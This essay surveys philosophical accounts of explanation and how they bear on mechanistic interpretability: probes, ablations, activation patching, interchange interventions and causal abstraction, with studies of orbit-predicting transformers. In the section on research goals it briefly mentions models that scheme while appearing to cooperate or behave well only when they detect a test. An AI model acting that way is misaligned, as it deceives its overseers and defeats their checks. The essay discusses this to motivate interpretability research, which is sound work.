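James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, has a more direct criterion. He considers an omitted detail irrelevant if changing it would not affect the outcome while the variables in the explanation stay fixed. For example, if a thin gas keeps the same temperature, volume and number of molecules, nearly any rearrangement of the molecules leaves the pressure unchanged. Molecules that all moved parallel to a wall would not press on it, but such exceptions are so improbable that nobody will ever see one.

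In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice (2014) say that an explanation that leaves out details needs an argument for why those details don't matter. One of their examples is a simulated fluid whose particles hop between points on a hexagonal grid. Nothing in real water moves this way, but the simulated fluid flows like water on a large scale. Batterman and Rice argue that the grid model can help explain real fluids because physicists can show that large-scale flow depends on only a few features, such as the conservation of momentum, and that the simulated and real fluids share them.

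Ross (2014) uses this account against Kaplan and Craver in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*. Neurons with quite different ion channels can all fire arbitrarily slowly when the stimulus is weak enough. Mathematicians have shown that the equations for all these neurons reduce to the same simple model near the point where firing begins. The model explains why the neurons behave alike, although its one variable does not stand for any particular channel. A mechanist can reply that why the neurons behave alike is a different question from how one of them fires. That seems right, so leaving out the ion channels can be harmless when explaining the shared behavior but a serious omission when explaining how a particular neuron fires.

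Daniel Dennett defends high-level descriptions on other grounds. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he holds that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A *glider* is an arrangement of five cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict where the glider will be after 400 steps without calculating what any cell does, as long as nothing gets in its way.

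Dennett accepts patterns with exceptions, and he thinks two people can reasonably prefer different compromises between brevity and error. But a short description can be useful without identifying the mechanism, as when a few epicycles summarize a long list of planetary positions.

### Prediction as the only test

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose, not by how realistic its assumptions are. He reasoned that all theories leave things out, so being unrealistic cannot count against any one of them. In his best-known example, someone could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion, even though he does not solve them. Friedman's view is a form of *instrumentalism*, which treats theories as tools for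 prediction.

Kepler used his substitute hypothesis for Mars this way, but such a tool is risky in untested conditions. Daniel Hausman compares Friedman's advice to buying a used car after a road test without looking under the hood. A test drive may be enough if all later roads are similar, but the state of the engine is a better guide to how the car will do elsewhere. Similarly, an engineer who had only tested the gas law near atmospheric pressure would see no sign in those results that a hydrogen tank at 700 bar will hold a third less than predicted. An engineer who also knew that molecules take up space would have reason to doubt the prediction.

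Friedman accepted that economists must specify where a theory works, but without any idea of the mechanism, they can only find out by trying the theory in each setting.

In practice, an explanation can leave out a detail if changing that detail, with the explanation's variables held fixed, would not change the behaviour. Whether a detail passes this test depends on which behaviour is being explained. Equal amounts of helium and xenon at the same temperature in identical containers exert the same pressure, but helium leaks through a tiny hole 5.7 times as fast. An explanation of the leak rate must therefore include the mass of the atoms, although an explanation of the pressure can omit it. The result of the test also depends on the conditions, as the hydrogen tank shows.

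An explanation that leaves out only irrelevant details can still be wrong about what it includes. Newton's stationary particles would give Boyle's law whatever their mass or colour, but real gases do not contain such particles. Researchers therefore need to check separately that the parts an explanation mentions exist and do what it claims.

### What counts as an explanation of a network

The same disagreements recur in work on neural networks, where researchers can change a detail by overwriting an activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a position close to the mechanists'. They define mechanistic interpretability as a search for explanations that concern the network itself rather than the larger software system around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace the steps from cause to effect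 without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate two meanings of *faithfulness*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's, layer by layer. Taken literally, the second standard is too strict. The logic circuit of Geiger and colleagues would fail it for skipping a layer, even though it is a correct account of their network. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi do allow for omissions. They endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that people must also choose how to measure precision, and that both choices depend on what the explanation is for.

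Several explanations may meet the four conditions. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects *explanatory virtues* for choosing between them. These are properties that, according to the paper, make an explanation more likely to be true. The table gives the main ones.

| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the data that researchers already had |
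| Fruitfulness | How probable it makes data that they collect later |
| Precision | How narrowly it restricts what the data could be |
| Co-explanation | How much better it accounts for the observations together than one by one |
| Unification | How well it ties together the range of observations it predicts |
| Simplicity | How few entities it has, or how short a description or program it needs |
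| Falsifiability | Whether it makes testable predictions |
| Being hard to vary | Whether every small change makes it worse |
| Lawfulness | Whether it draws on general principles about networks |

They define each of these, mostly mathematically. For co-explanation, for example, the probability of all the observations together is divided by the product of their separate probabilities, and the co-explanation is the logarithm of the result. Suppose an explanation implies that two units always switch on and off together and are on half the time. The probability of seeing both on is then ½, and the product of their separate probabilities is ¼, so the co-explanation is log<sub>2</sub>(½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit. If the units were independent, it would be zero.

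An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*

An extra epicycle that improves the fit only slightly would lower this score. But the formula uses only existing data, so it can't show whether an addition will improve the fit to new data.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. None of these guarantees a correct mechanism. Kepler's substitute hypothesis, for example, was fruitful by their definition because it predicted new oppositions, but its mechanism was wrong. They also allow researchers to count data gathered in a deliberate attempt to refute the explanation toward its fruitfulness, which would be a much better test.

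Different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently, and a short explanation is not always mechanistic. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) find that researchers who extract equations from data often call an equation interpretable just because it has few terms. They argue that understanding the mechanism matters more, and that having fewer terms is sometimes a disadvantage.

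Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use the virtues to rate current methods. They find that circuits, which trace a behaviour to particular components, do well on causal detail but rarely explain several behaviours at once. They are more doubtful about *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Explanations built from these patterns may be easy to vary, because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary and some of its patterns have little effect on the model's behaviour.

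The *compact proofs* method uses an explanation of a neural network to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but that can take an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation shortens the proof by showing which details it can skip. If the explanation skips details that matter, the guaranteed accuracy falls, and the size of the drop measures how much they matter. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

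### Useful falsehoods and missing exceptions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thinks explanations can be useful even when they are probably false. His *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* considers whether future AI systems will run an explicit search, comparing possible actions internally, or do something weirder and more complicated. He thinks the second answer is much more likely, but it predicts almost nothing because it covers so many possibilities. A specific model gives predictions that people can check, and these may be accurate even if the model is not literally true. Hubinger also recommends building several independent models and putting more trust in the predictions they share.

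Hubinger's advice amounts to informally varying the omitted detail. If very different mechanisms would all produce the same behaviour, it matters less which of them is real. But this only covers mechanisms that somebody has thought of, and none of the four explanations Hodgkin and Huxley proposed in 1945 was right. A reply to Hubinger's post points out, and he agrees, that in some fields plausible models lead to very different predictions, so picking one would not help.

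In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that large networks have short mechanistic explanations. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and he thinks a paragraph is unlikely to capture its behaviour. If one could, the model could probably be far smaller. Summaries also tend to drop rare cases, where a system is most likely to be dangerous. Hendrycks recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking molecules.

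A large system does not always need a long explanation. A complete description of a litre of air would be far larger than any network's weights, yet three numbers are enough to calculate its pressure. But the gas law works because an enormous number of interchangeable molecules average out, and we have no general reason to expect the same of a network's weights, because training can use any weight to store an exception. Hendrycks therefore has a strong case against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a weaker one against a short explanation of a single behaviour.

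Another reply to Hubinger's post suggests making such disputes measurable by calculating how much of a model's performance a manual of a given length can account for. In its invented example, a model with 100 billion weights has an average prediction error of 2 nats (a unit of information), while predictions made from a 300-kilobyte manual that people can understand have an error of 2.5 nats. The half-nat difference would measure how much the manual leaves out, but not whether the omissions are dangerous.

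### How much do researchers need to understand?

In 2025 this became a dispute about what interpretability research is for. In March, Google DeepMind researchers announced they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. AI Frontiers reports that the method had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In December the company's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now prefers to start from a specific safety problem, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks that stand in for the real problem.

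Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants researchers to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, partly because a model's behaviour may not reveal whether it is scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. He also expects this understanding to carry over better to future models. As a sign of progress, he cites his group's small language models, which are trained so that most of their weights are zero. Their circuits are smaller and easier to follow, but the models are much more expensive to train than ordinary ones of equal ability.

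Like Friedman, the DeepMind team judges a method by its success on a task, but the team still studies the inside of models and does not claim that mechanisms are irrelevant. Its approach makes sense for a tool such as a filter for harmful messages, where researchers can collect new examples and find the errors. It is much less reassuring for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Such a model could pass every test of its outputs while the explanation omits the detail that determines what it does afterwards.

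## What can a network's outputs reveal about its mechanism?

A neural network trained on planetary orbits can predict a planet's next position very accurately. This accuracy doesn't show that the network has learned Newton's laws, because Kepler's ellipses also give accurate positions, and he found them with a mistaken idea of the forces involved. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained such a network and tested whether its success at orbits carried over to other problems in Newtonian physics.

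### A network that predicts orbits

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Vafa and colleagues based the orbits' shapes on those of known planets around other stars and ignored the planets' gravitational pull on one another. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 1/70 of the distance from Earth to the Sun, so the network predicted a bin instead of an exact number.

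The network was a transformer with 109 million weights. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When predicting one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position. At a hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

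None of this shows that the network calculates forces. A simulated planet pulled only by its star moves on an exact ellipse, and the simulation itself found each position by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. A network that fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued along it would predict just as well as one that used Newton's law. Both methods give the same positions on these orbits, so more orbits of the same kind or more precise positions would not show which one the network uses.

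### Learning from a few examples

Vafa and colleagues looked instead at how the network learns a new task from only a few examples. Many rules fit a small set of examples, and a network's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some of these rules rather than others. They argue that if the network predicts orbits using masses, positions and velocities, it should tend to learn rules that depend on those quantities. They call their test for this an *inductive bias probe*.

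The test is easiest to follow in a simpler case from the same study, in which a walker on a line of five positions goes left, goes right or stays put at each step. Starting from position 1, the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same *state*. The network learns to predict legal next moves from sequences of earlier moves and is never given the walker's position.

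The experimenters then label every position 0 or 1 at random and *fine-tune* the network, which means training it further, on 100 labelled examples. Afterwards they record its outputs for other sequences. They do all this 100 times with new random labels, starting from the original network each time, and calculate two scores:

- The first is high if the network gives the same output for sequences that lead to the same state.
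- The second is high if it gives different outputs for sequences that lead to different states.

Two positions often get the same label by chance, so the second score is informative only over many rounds of labelling. Both scores are needed because a network that always outputs 0 would do perfectly on the first and terribly on the second.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the test to Othello, a board game in which players place pieces and flip their opponent's. The networks received only lists of moves from 20 million games, and the state was the arrangement of pieces on the board. The table gives some of the scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

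| Task and network | Same state, same output | Different states, different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Line of five positions, transformer without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line of five positions, transformer trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Line of five positions, LSTM trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer without earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, transformer trained on moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

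All the networks trained on moves did very well at their original task. Their top prediction was always legal on the line and was legal at least 99.2 percent of the time in Othello. Yet training the transformer on Othello moves left its first score almost unchanged and lowered its second. On the line, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew to five.

The networks seem to have grouped states by which moves were legal. On the line, for example, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so training a network only to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish them. Many Othello boards also have the same legal moves. The trained transformer's second score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often put pieces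 in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right.

For orbits, the labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so no network could work out the mass from positions alone, which may have made the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues also tried a version with two bodies of similar mass and gave the network two labelled points from every orbit in the test, but it still did badly.

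### Five formulas for gravity

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, its size is

*F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*²

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. They first gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

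For a larger test, they fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)) and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*<sub>1</sub>). Three of the five did not contain the distance.

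The search could have found Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also ran it on a second set of predictions, made by a simple program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar cases in the training data. The search found the correct formula in all five samples.

They conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which goes further than the evidence. Each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and the network's prediction for a point does not depend on which sample includes it. More likely, no short formula describes the predictions well, and the search found a different bad fit each time. The results are still good evidence that the fine-tuned network did not calculate Newtonian forces.

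The same study tested three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on a similar task. Each received a planet's position at 450 points in time and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that these ten numbers were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other points were poor. But language models learn from large amounts of text about physics, so failing this task is weak evidence that they contain nothing about Newton's law.

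### Absent or unused?

The same question applies to the orbit network. It may have failed because it contained nothing like a force, or because fine-tuning did not use what it contained.

Some of the Othello results point to the second possibility. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on three further tasks that depend on the board, such as predicting which player has more pieces. On that task, a transformer first trained to predict moves was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one trained from scratch. So learning the moves had taught it something useful about the board, even though it scored poorly on the inductive bias probe. Networks that did better on the probe also tended to do better on these tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

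Other researchers had already found the board state encoded in a network trained on Othello. They used *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's activations, fitted to predict a quantity such as whether a square is occupied. Changing the activations along the directions found by the probes also changed the network's moves, according to the summary of this work in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Vafa and colleagues studied different networks, so the results do not conflict. A network could also use the board state to choose moves but fail to use it on a new task.

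*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives a clearer example of such a failure. Park trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks received a code for each city but never its coordinates. After training on all seven types of question, a network had a recognizable world map in its activations.

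Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the network on one type of question about them. After training on distance questions, the network could answer those questions about the new cities but could not use the cities in any other task. After training on angle questions, it improved on all the other tasks as well. Park suspects that either the map is more fragmented than it looks or the training procedure doesn't make the right changes to the weights. The network started with the same map whether it was trained on distances or angles, so failure after fine-tuning does not show that the map was missing.

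Language models can fail to use information in their activations. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed arbitrary words on a grid and gave four models a long random walk between neighbouring words. As the walk went on, words close together on the grid came to have similar activations.

When the models continued the walk immediately, they reliably chose a neighbouring word. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although the grid was just as clear in their activations. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if a probe can find it but it plays no causal role in the response.

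Results were more mixed on a harder task, in which the models had to work out a rule such as "go two squares down" from a few examples. Even on the easier grids, they were right only about 40 percent of the time. Some exceeded 75 percent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. But in this task the activations for the words in the examples also reflected the grid less accurately, so part of the structure the models needed was missing there.

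Whether forces are absent from a network or present but unused matters for explaining how it predicts orbits, though it may not matter to an engineer who wants to adapt the network to a new physics problem. The outputs of a fine-tuned network cannot settle the question. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the network that fails the test is not exactly the same as the one that predicted the orbits.

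### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined activations directly. They began with the network released by Vafa and colleagues, which represents each of the 7,000 bins by a list of numbers. These lists are random at the start of training, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones. After training, a linear probe could recover a bin's coordinate from its list with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that this imprecision makes it impossible to calculate distances reliably, let alone forces. However, the lists might encode coordinates more precisely in a form that a linear probe can't read, and the network's accurate predictions suggest that it gets precise positions from somewhere.

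They then trained smaller transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added so that the networks would learn to tolerate small errors. The main thing they varied was the *context length*, the number of past positions available for each prediction. Newton's law needs only two. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the star, *M* the star's mass and Δ*t* a short time step, then approximately

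**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) = 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − (*GM*/*r*³)**r**(*t*)Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at its current speed, and the last adds the star's pull. An ellipse, however, is easier to fit with many positions, especially if they are noisy.

To tell the two approaches apart, Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for quantities that describe the force and quantities that describe the ellipse, including the lengths of its axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. They report the best R² they found anywhere in each network.

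| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

At intermediate lengths, increasing the context made the ellipse steadily easier to read from the network and the force harder to read. The researchers call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian.

The Keplerian network also made better predictions, probably because noise in a single position matters less when there are a hundred. Choosing the more accurate network would have meant choosing the one that looks less like Newton's theory.

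The probes therefore reveal a difference that accuracy on ordinary orbits would not. But an R² of 0.9 is still high, so each network also contains much of the information associated with the other approach. This is not surprising, because *GM* is the same for every orbit in these data. The force therefore depends only on the planet's position, and two exact positions determine the whole ellipse. Cutting the context to two positions would not have worked for the data of Vafa and colleagues, where the star's mass varied and a network would need at least a third position to infer how strongly the star pulls.

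A probe also cannot show that the network uses what the probe finds. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum and could read the pendulum's energy from the network's activations with an R² of 1.00. When they replaced the energy value with one from another state, the prediction changed no more than after a similar change in a random direction. The pendulum's position and speed already determine its motion, so the network could predict it without using the energy. Liu and colleagues did not try any such intervention, so their evidence that the short-context network calculates with forces is only suggestive.

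In an earlier study, *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024), Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark looked for the method that transformers use to predict the motion of a simple oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. They set a higher standard by requiring causal evidence as well as successful probes before concluding that the networks used a known numerical method.

Sometimes a probe succeeds because of regularities in the data that have little to do with the network. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) proposes checking for this in language models by running the same analysis on static word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that capture how words are related in text. If the analysis works equally well on them, its success on the language model is weak evidence that the model contains anything more elaborate.

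Liu and colleagues present their work as explaining why forces did not appear in the earlier network's internal representations. But Vafa and colleagues deliberately did not search those representations and tested only outputs after fine-tuning. The earlier network might contain forces that fine-tuning failed to use, and the short-context network might do no better on the fine-tuning test. A proper comparison would require running both kinds of test on the same network.

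Outputs could still help identify the mechanism if the inputs were more unusual. Suppose something knocks the planet onto a new orbit halfway through a sequence. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions should adjust almost at once, but one that fits a single ellipse to a hundred positions should make wrong predictions until the old positions drop out of its context. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would handle unfamiliar situations better in general.

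### Explanations that fail on new inputs

Inputs that differ systematically from the training data, called *out of distribution*, can expose faults in an explanation as well as in a network. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with networks that match brackets.

In a sequence such as `( [ ] {`, the next closing bracket has to be `}`, because `{` is the most recent bracket still open. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The first layer seemed to determine how deeply nested each position was, and the attention head in the second layer seemed to use this to find the bracket that needed closing.

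An attention head works by comparing lists of numbers. It computes a *query* for the current position and a *key* for each position it can attend to, and positions whose keys match the query best receive the most attention. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways:

- **Dimension reduction** kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most.
- **Clustering** replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical ones.
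- **One-hot attention** gave all the attention to the single best match, where the original head could spread it over several positions.

Researchers often use such simplifications to make a network easier to interpret. The simplified network serves as a high-level explanation of the original, and it is easy to test because it can process new inputs.

A version of the network simplified to four dimensions reproduced nearly all of the original's predictions on bracket arrangements like those in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. A version simplified by clustering had a similar problem. A researcher who relied on either version would have wrongly expected the original network to fail on some new arrangements.

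One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction, making the network look more accurate than it was. It matched the original well on new arrangements, but not on sequences nested more than ten deep. The original was right about 75 percent of the time on those, and the simplified version did slightly better. The result also shows that an explanation can pass one out-of-distribution test and fail another.

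Errors at different depths suggest why dimension reduction failed. The main directions captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even. Those might be enough for familiar sequences, but deeper ones require finer distinctions. An eight-dimensional version still did badly at some depths just beyond ten, where the original often succeeded. The missing directions were like the volume of gas molecules, which the ideal gas law leaves out and which is negligible only at low pressure.

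The 1,000 training sequences used for dimension reduction and clustering determined what both methods kept. A more varied sample might have helped, but Friedman and colleagues doubt it would always be enough. A feature can matter for unfamiliar inputs but account for little of the variation in a network's activations, so a method that keeps the largest variations may discard it.

They found a similar problem in networks trained to predict the next character in Java programs. Reducing the dimensions of an attention head changed more predictions in other programming languages than in Java. The effect was not clearly different for Java programs with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because real programs contain other clues about which bracket comes next.

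The problem was worst when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. After the researchers simplified one head, the network made the same prediction as before in 75 percent of such cases in Java and in as few as 61 percent in other languages. This head appeared to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger errors.

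Explanations of single neurons can also depend on the choice of inputs. Researchers often name a neuron after the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) did this for neurons in the language model BERT and found that the same neuron could seem to stand for different things in different collections of text. A name based on one collection may describe those examples correctly and still be wrong about what the neuron does in general.

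Neuroscientists have had similar trouble. Friedman and colleagues point out that early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids, but some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Experiments with bars and grids alone could not have revealed what these neurons respond to.

Later work has found the same weakness in other methods. *World Properties without World Models* cites studies in which probes meant to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true failed to generalize in basic ways. Liao and Cao compared networks and found that probes could recover the relevant quantity perfectly from every one, yet some did far worse than others on out-of-distribution inputs. Accuracy on those inputs had a correlation of 0.97 with how strongly a network used the quantity.

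Explanations may also fail to carry over from one network to another. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that researchers usually study circuits in a single network and often don't know whether the same circuits exist in a larger one, or in one trained from a different random start. They cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which found that high-level mechanisms were consistent across network sizes and stages of training. This is some reason to expect a general description of a circuit to carry over better than a list of its parts.

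## What do interventions inside a network test?

Because a probe can't show what a network uses, researchers also change activations during a run and see how the output changes. What they can learn from this depends on which activation they change, what they replace it with and how they score the outcome.

Suppose the three-bit device is a network that computes *s* = *a* + *b*, then outputs 1 if *s* + *c* is at least 2. The observer has seen only the four inputs where *b* and *c* differ, and believes that the device copies *a*. The observer opens the network, finds the unit that holds *s*, and mistakes it for the unit that stores the copy of *a*. The mistake is understandable because, on those four inputs, *s* is 0 or 1 when *a* is 0, and 1 or 2 when *a* is 1.

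### Ablation and activation patching

An *ablation* replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a randomly chosen input. The resulting drop in performance measures how much the component mattered.

If the observer sets *s* to 0, the network outputs 0 on every input, because *c* alone can't reach 2. But it would also output 0 on every input if the unit stored a copy of *a* and the observer set that to 0. The ablation shows that the unit matters, but not what it stores. The result also depends on the replacement value. If the observer instead sets *s* to 1, its average over the four inputs, the network outputs *c*. The two ablations each leave two of the four outputs correct, but they differ in which two.

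*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. A common test case is GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the score is the model's *logit* (its raw score before conversion to a probability) for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". Researchers run this *clean* prompt and a *corrupted* version that no longer leads the model to the right name. They then repeat the corrupted run with some activations copied from the clean one and calculate

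recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

If the scores are 3 for the clean run, −1 for the corrupted run and 2 for the patched run, the patch recovers three quarters of the difference. Barez and colleagues warn that this fraction becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close together, and that it can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured recovery on this task for circuits of several sizes. Restoring three attention heads recovered 96.4 percent on average, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2 percent. The three heads act late in the network, so their activations from the clean run already contain the results of earlier heads' work. The small gain from restoring the other ten is therefore not evidence that those heads do almost nothing.

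### Judging a circuit

Researchers who propose a circuit usually want to show several things about it. Definitions vary between papers, but the table gives the usual tests.

| Property | What the test should show |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablating the circuit damages the behaviour |
| Sufficiency | The behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated |
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone behaves like the full network |
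| Completeness | The circuit and the full network still behave alike after the same components are ablated in both |
| Minimality | Every component in the circuit makes a difference, at least once some of the others are gone |

Many researchers call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient.

The tests are separate because networks often do the same job in more than one way. For example, in the pair network, which has one unit for each pair of bits, the input 1 1 1 activates all three units, and any one of them is enough to make the output 1. The unit for *a* and *b* is therefore sufficient on this input but not necessary. As a one-unit circuit, it is faithful and minimal but not complete, because ablating the unit in both the circuit and the full network changes the circuit's output to 0 while the network still outputs 1.

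The circuit with all three units is complete, but removing any one of them doesn't change the output. A minimality test that removed only one unit at a time would therefore reject all three. To avoid this, the definition allows researchers to ablate other components first. Once two units are gone, the output depends on the third.

Such redundancy is one reason strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour. They recommend comparing each result with the effect of ablating the same number of randomly chosen components, because damage to any large enough part of a network may hurt performance. They also recommend measuring *specificity*, which is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour as a share of its effects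 on a set of behaviours. This measure could help researchers avoid mistakes like concluding that a transistor is specific to the game Donkey Kong, because a low value would mean that the component also affects other behaviours.

### Swapping values between inputs

In an interchange intervention, researchers run a network on one input, the *base*, but replace an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on another input, the *source*. Geiger and colleagues note that others call this activation patching or resampling ablation. To test causal abstraction, researchers pair the intervention with an explanation that predicts the outcome of each swap.

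For instance, the observer can take *s* from the source 0 1 0 and put it into a run on the base 1 0 1. If the unit stored a copy of *a*, the swap would change its value from 1 to 0 and the output would be 0. The network still outputs 1, because both inputs give *s* = 1 and the swap changes nothing. The explanation had correctly predicted the network's ordinary output on both inputs.

*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps whose outcome the explanation predicts. The four familiar inputs make 16 ordered pairs of source and base, including each input paired with itself. Two of the bases have *c* = 0 and two have *c* = 1, so each row of the table covers four swaps.

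| Source | Predicted output (*a* in source) | *s* in source | Output if base has *c* = 0 | Output if base has *c* = 1 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |

The accuracy is 12/16, or 75 percent. Four of the 16 are self-swaps, which leave the network unchanged, so the explanation was bound to get them right. Without them, the accuracy is 8/12, or 67 percent. The correct explanation, that the unit holds *a* + *b*, predicts all 16 correctly.

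A few swaps are therefore enough to expose the mistake, even though they use only these four inputs, because a swap can create an internal state that none of the four produces on its own. For example, putting *s* from 0 1 0 into a run on 0 0 1 combines *s* = 1 with *c* = 1. The network would normally reach that combination on 0 1 1, an input the observer has never seen and on which the explanation fails.

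Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that an IIA of 100 percent makes the explanation faithful under the set of interventions the researchers performed. Other interventions remain untested. They add that 100 percent is uncommon in practice.

### Causal abstraction

IIA is a practical approximation to *causal abstraction*, which Geiger and colleagues define more strictly. They treat both the network and the explanation as causal models. A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Running the model means applying the rules in order until every variable has a value. An intervention replaces one or more of the rules with constants.

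Let *L* be the low-level model (the network) and *H* the high-level one (the explanation). Two translations connect them: τ turns a complete set of low-level values into high-level values, and ω turns low-level interventions into high-level ones. The explanation is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>)

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the explanation. Both routes must end with the same values for all the high-level variables, including the intermediate ones.

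In the most common version, *constructive* abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and the groups don't overlap. A rule for each group maps its activations to a value of the high-level variable.

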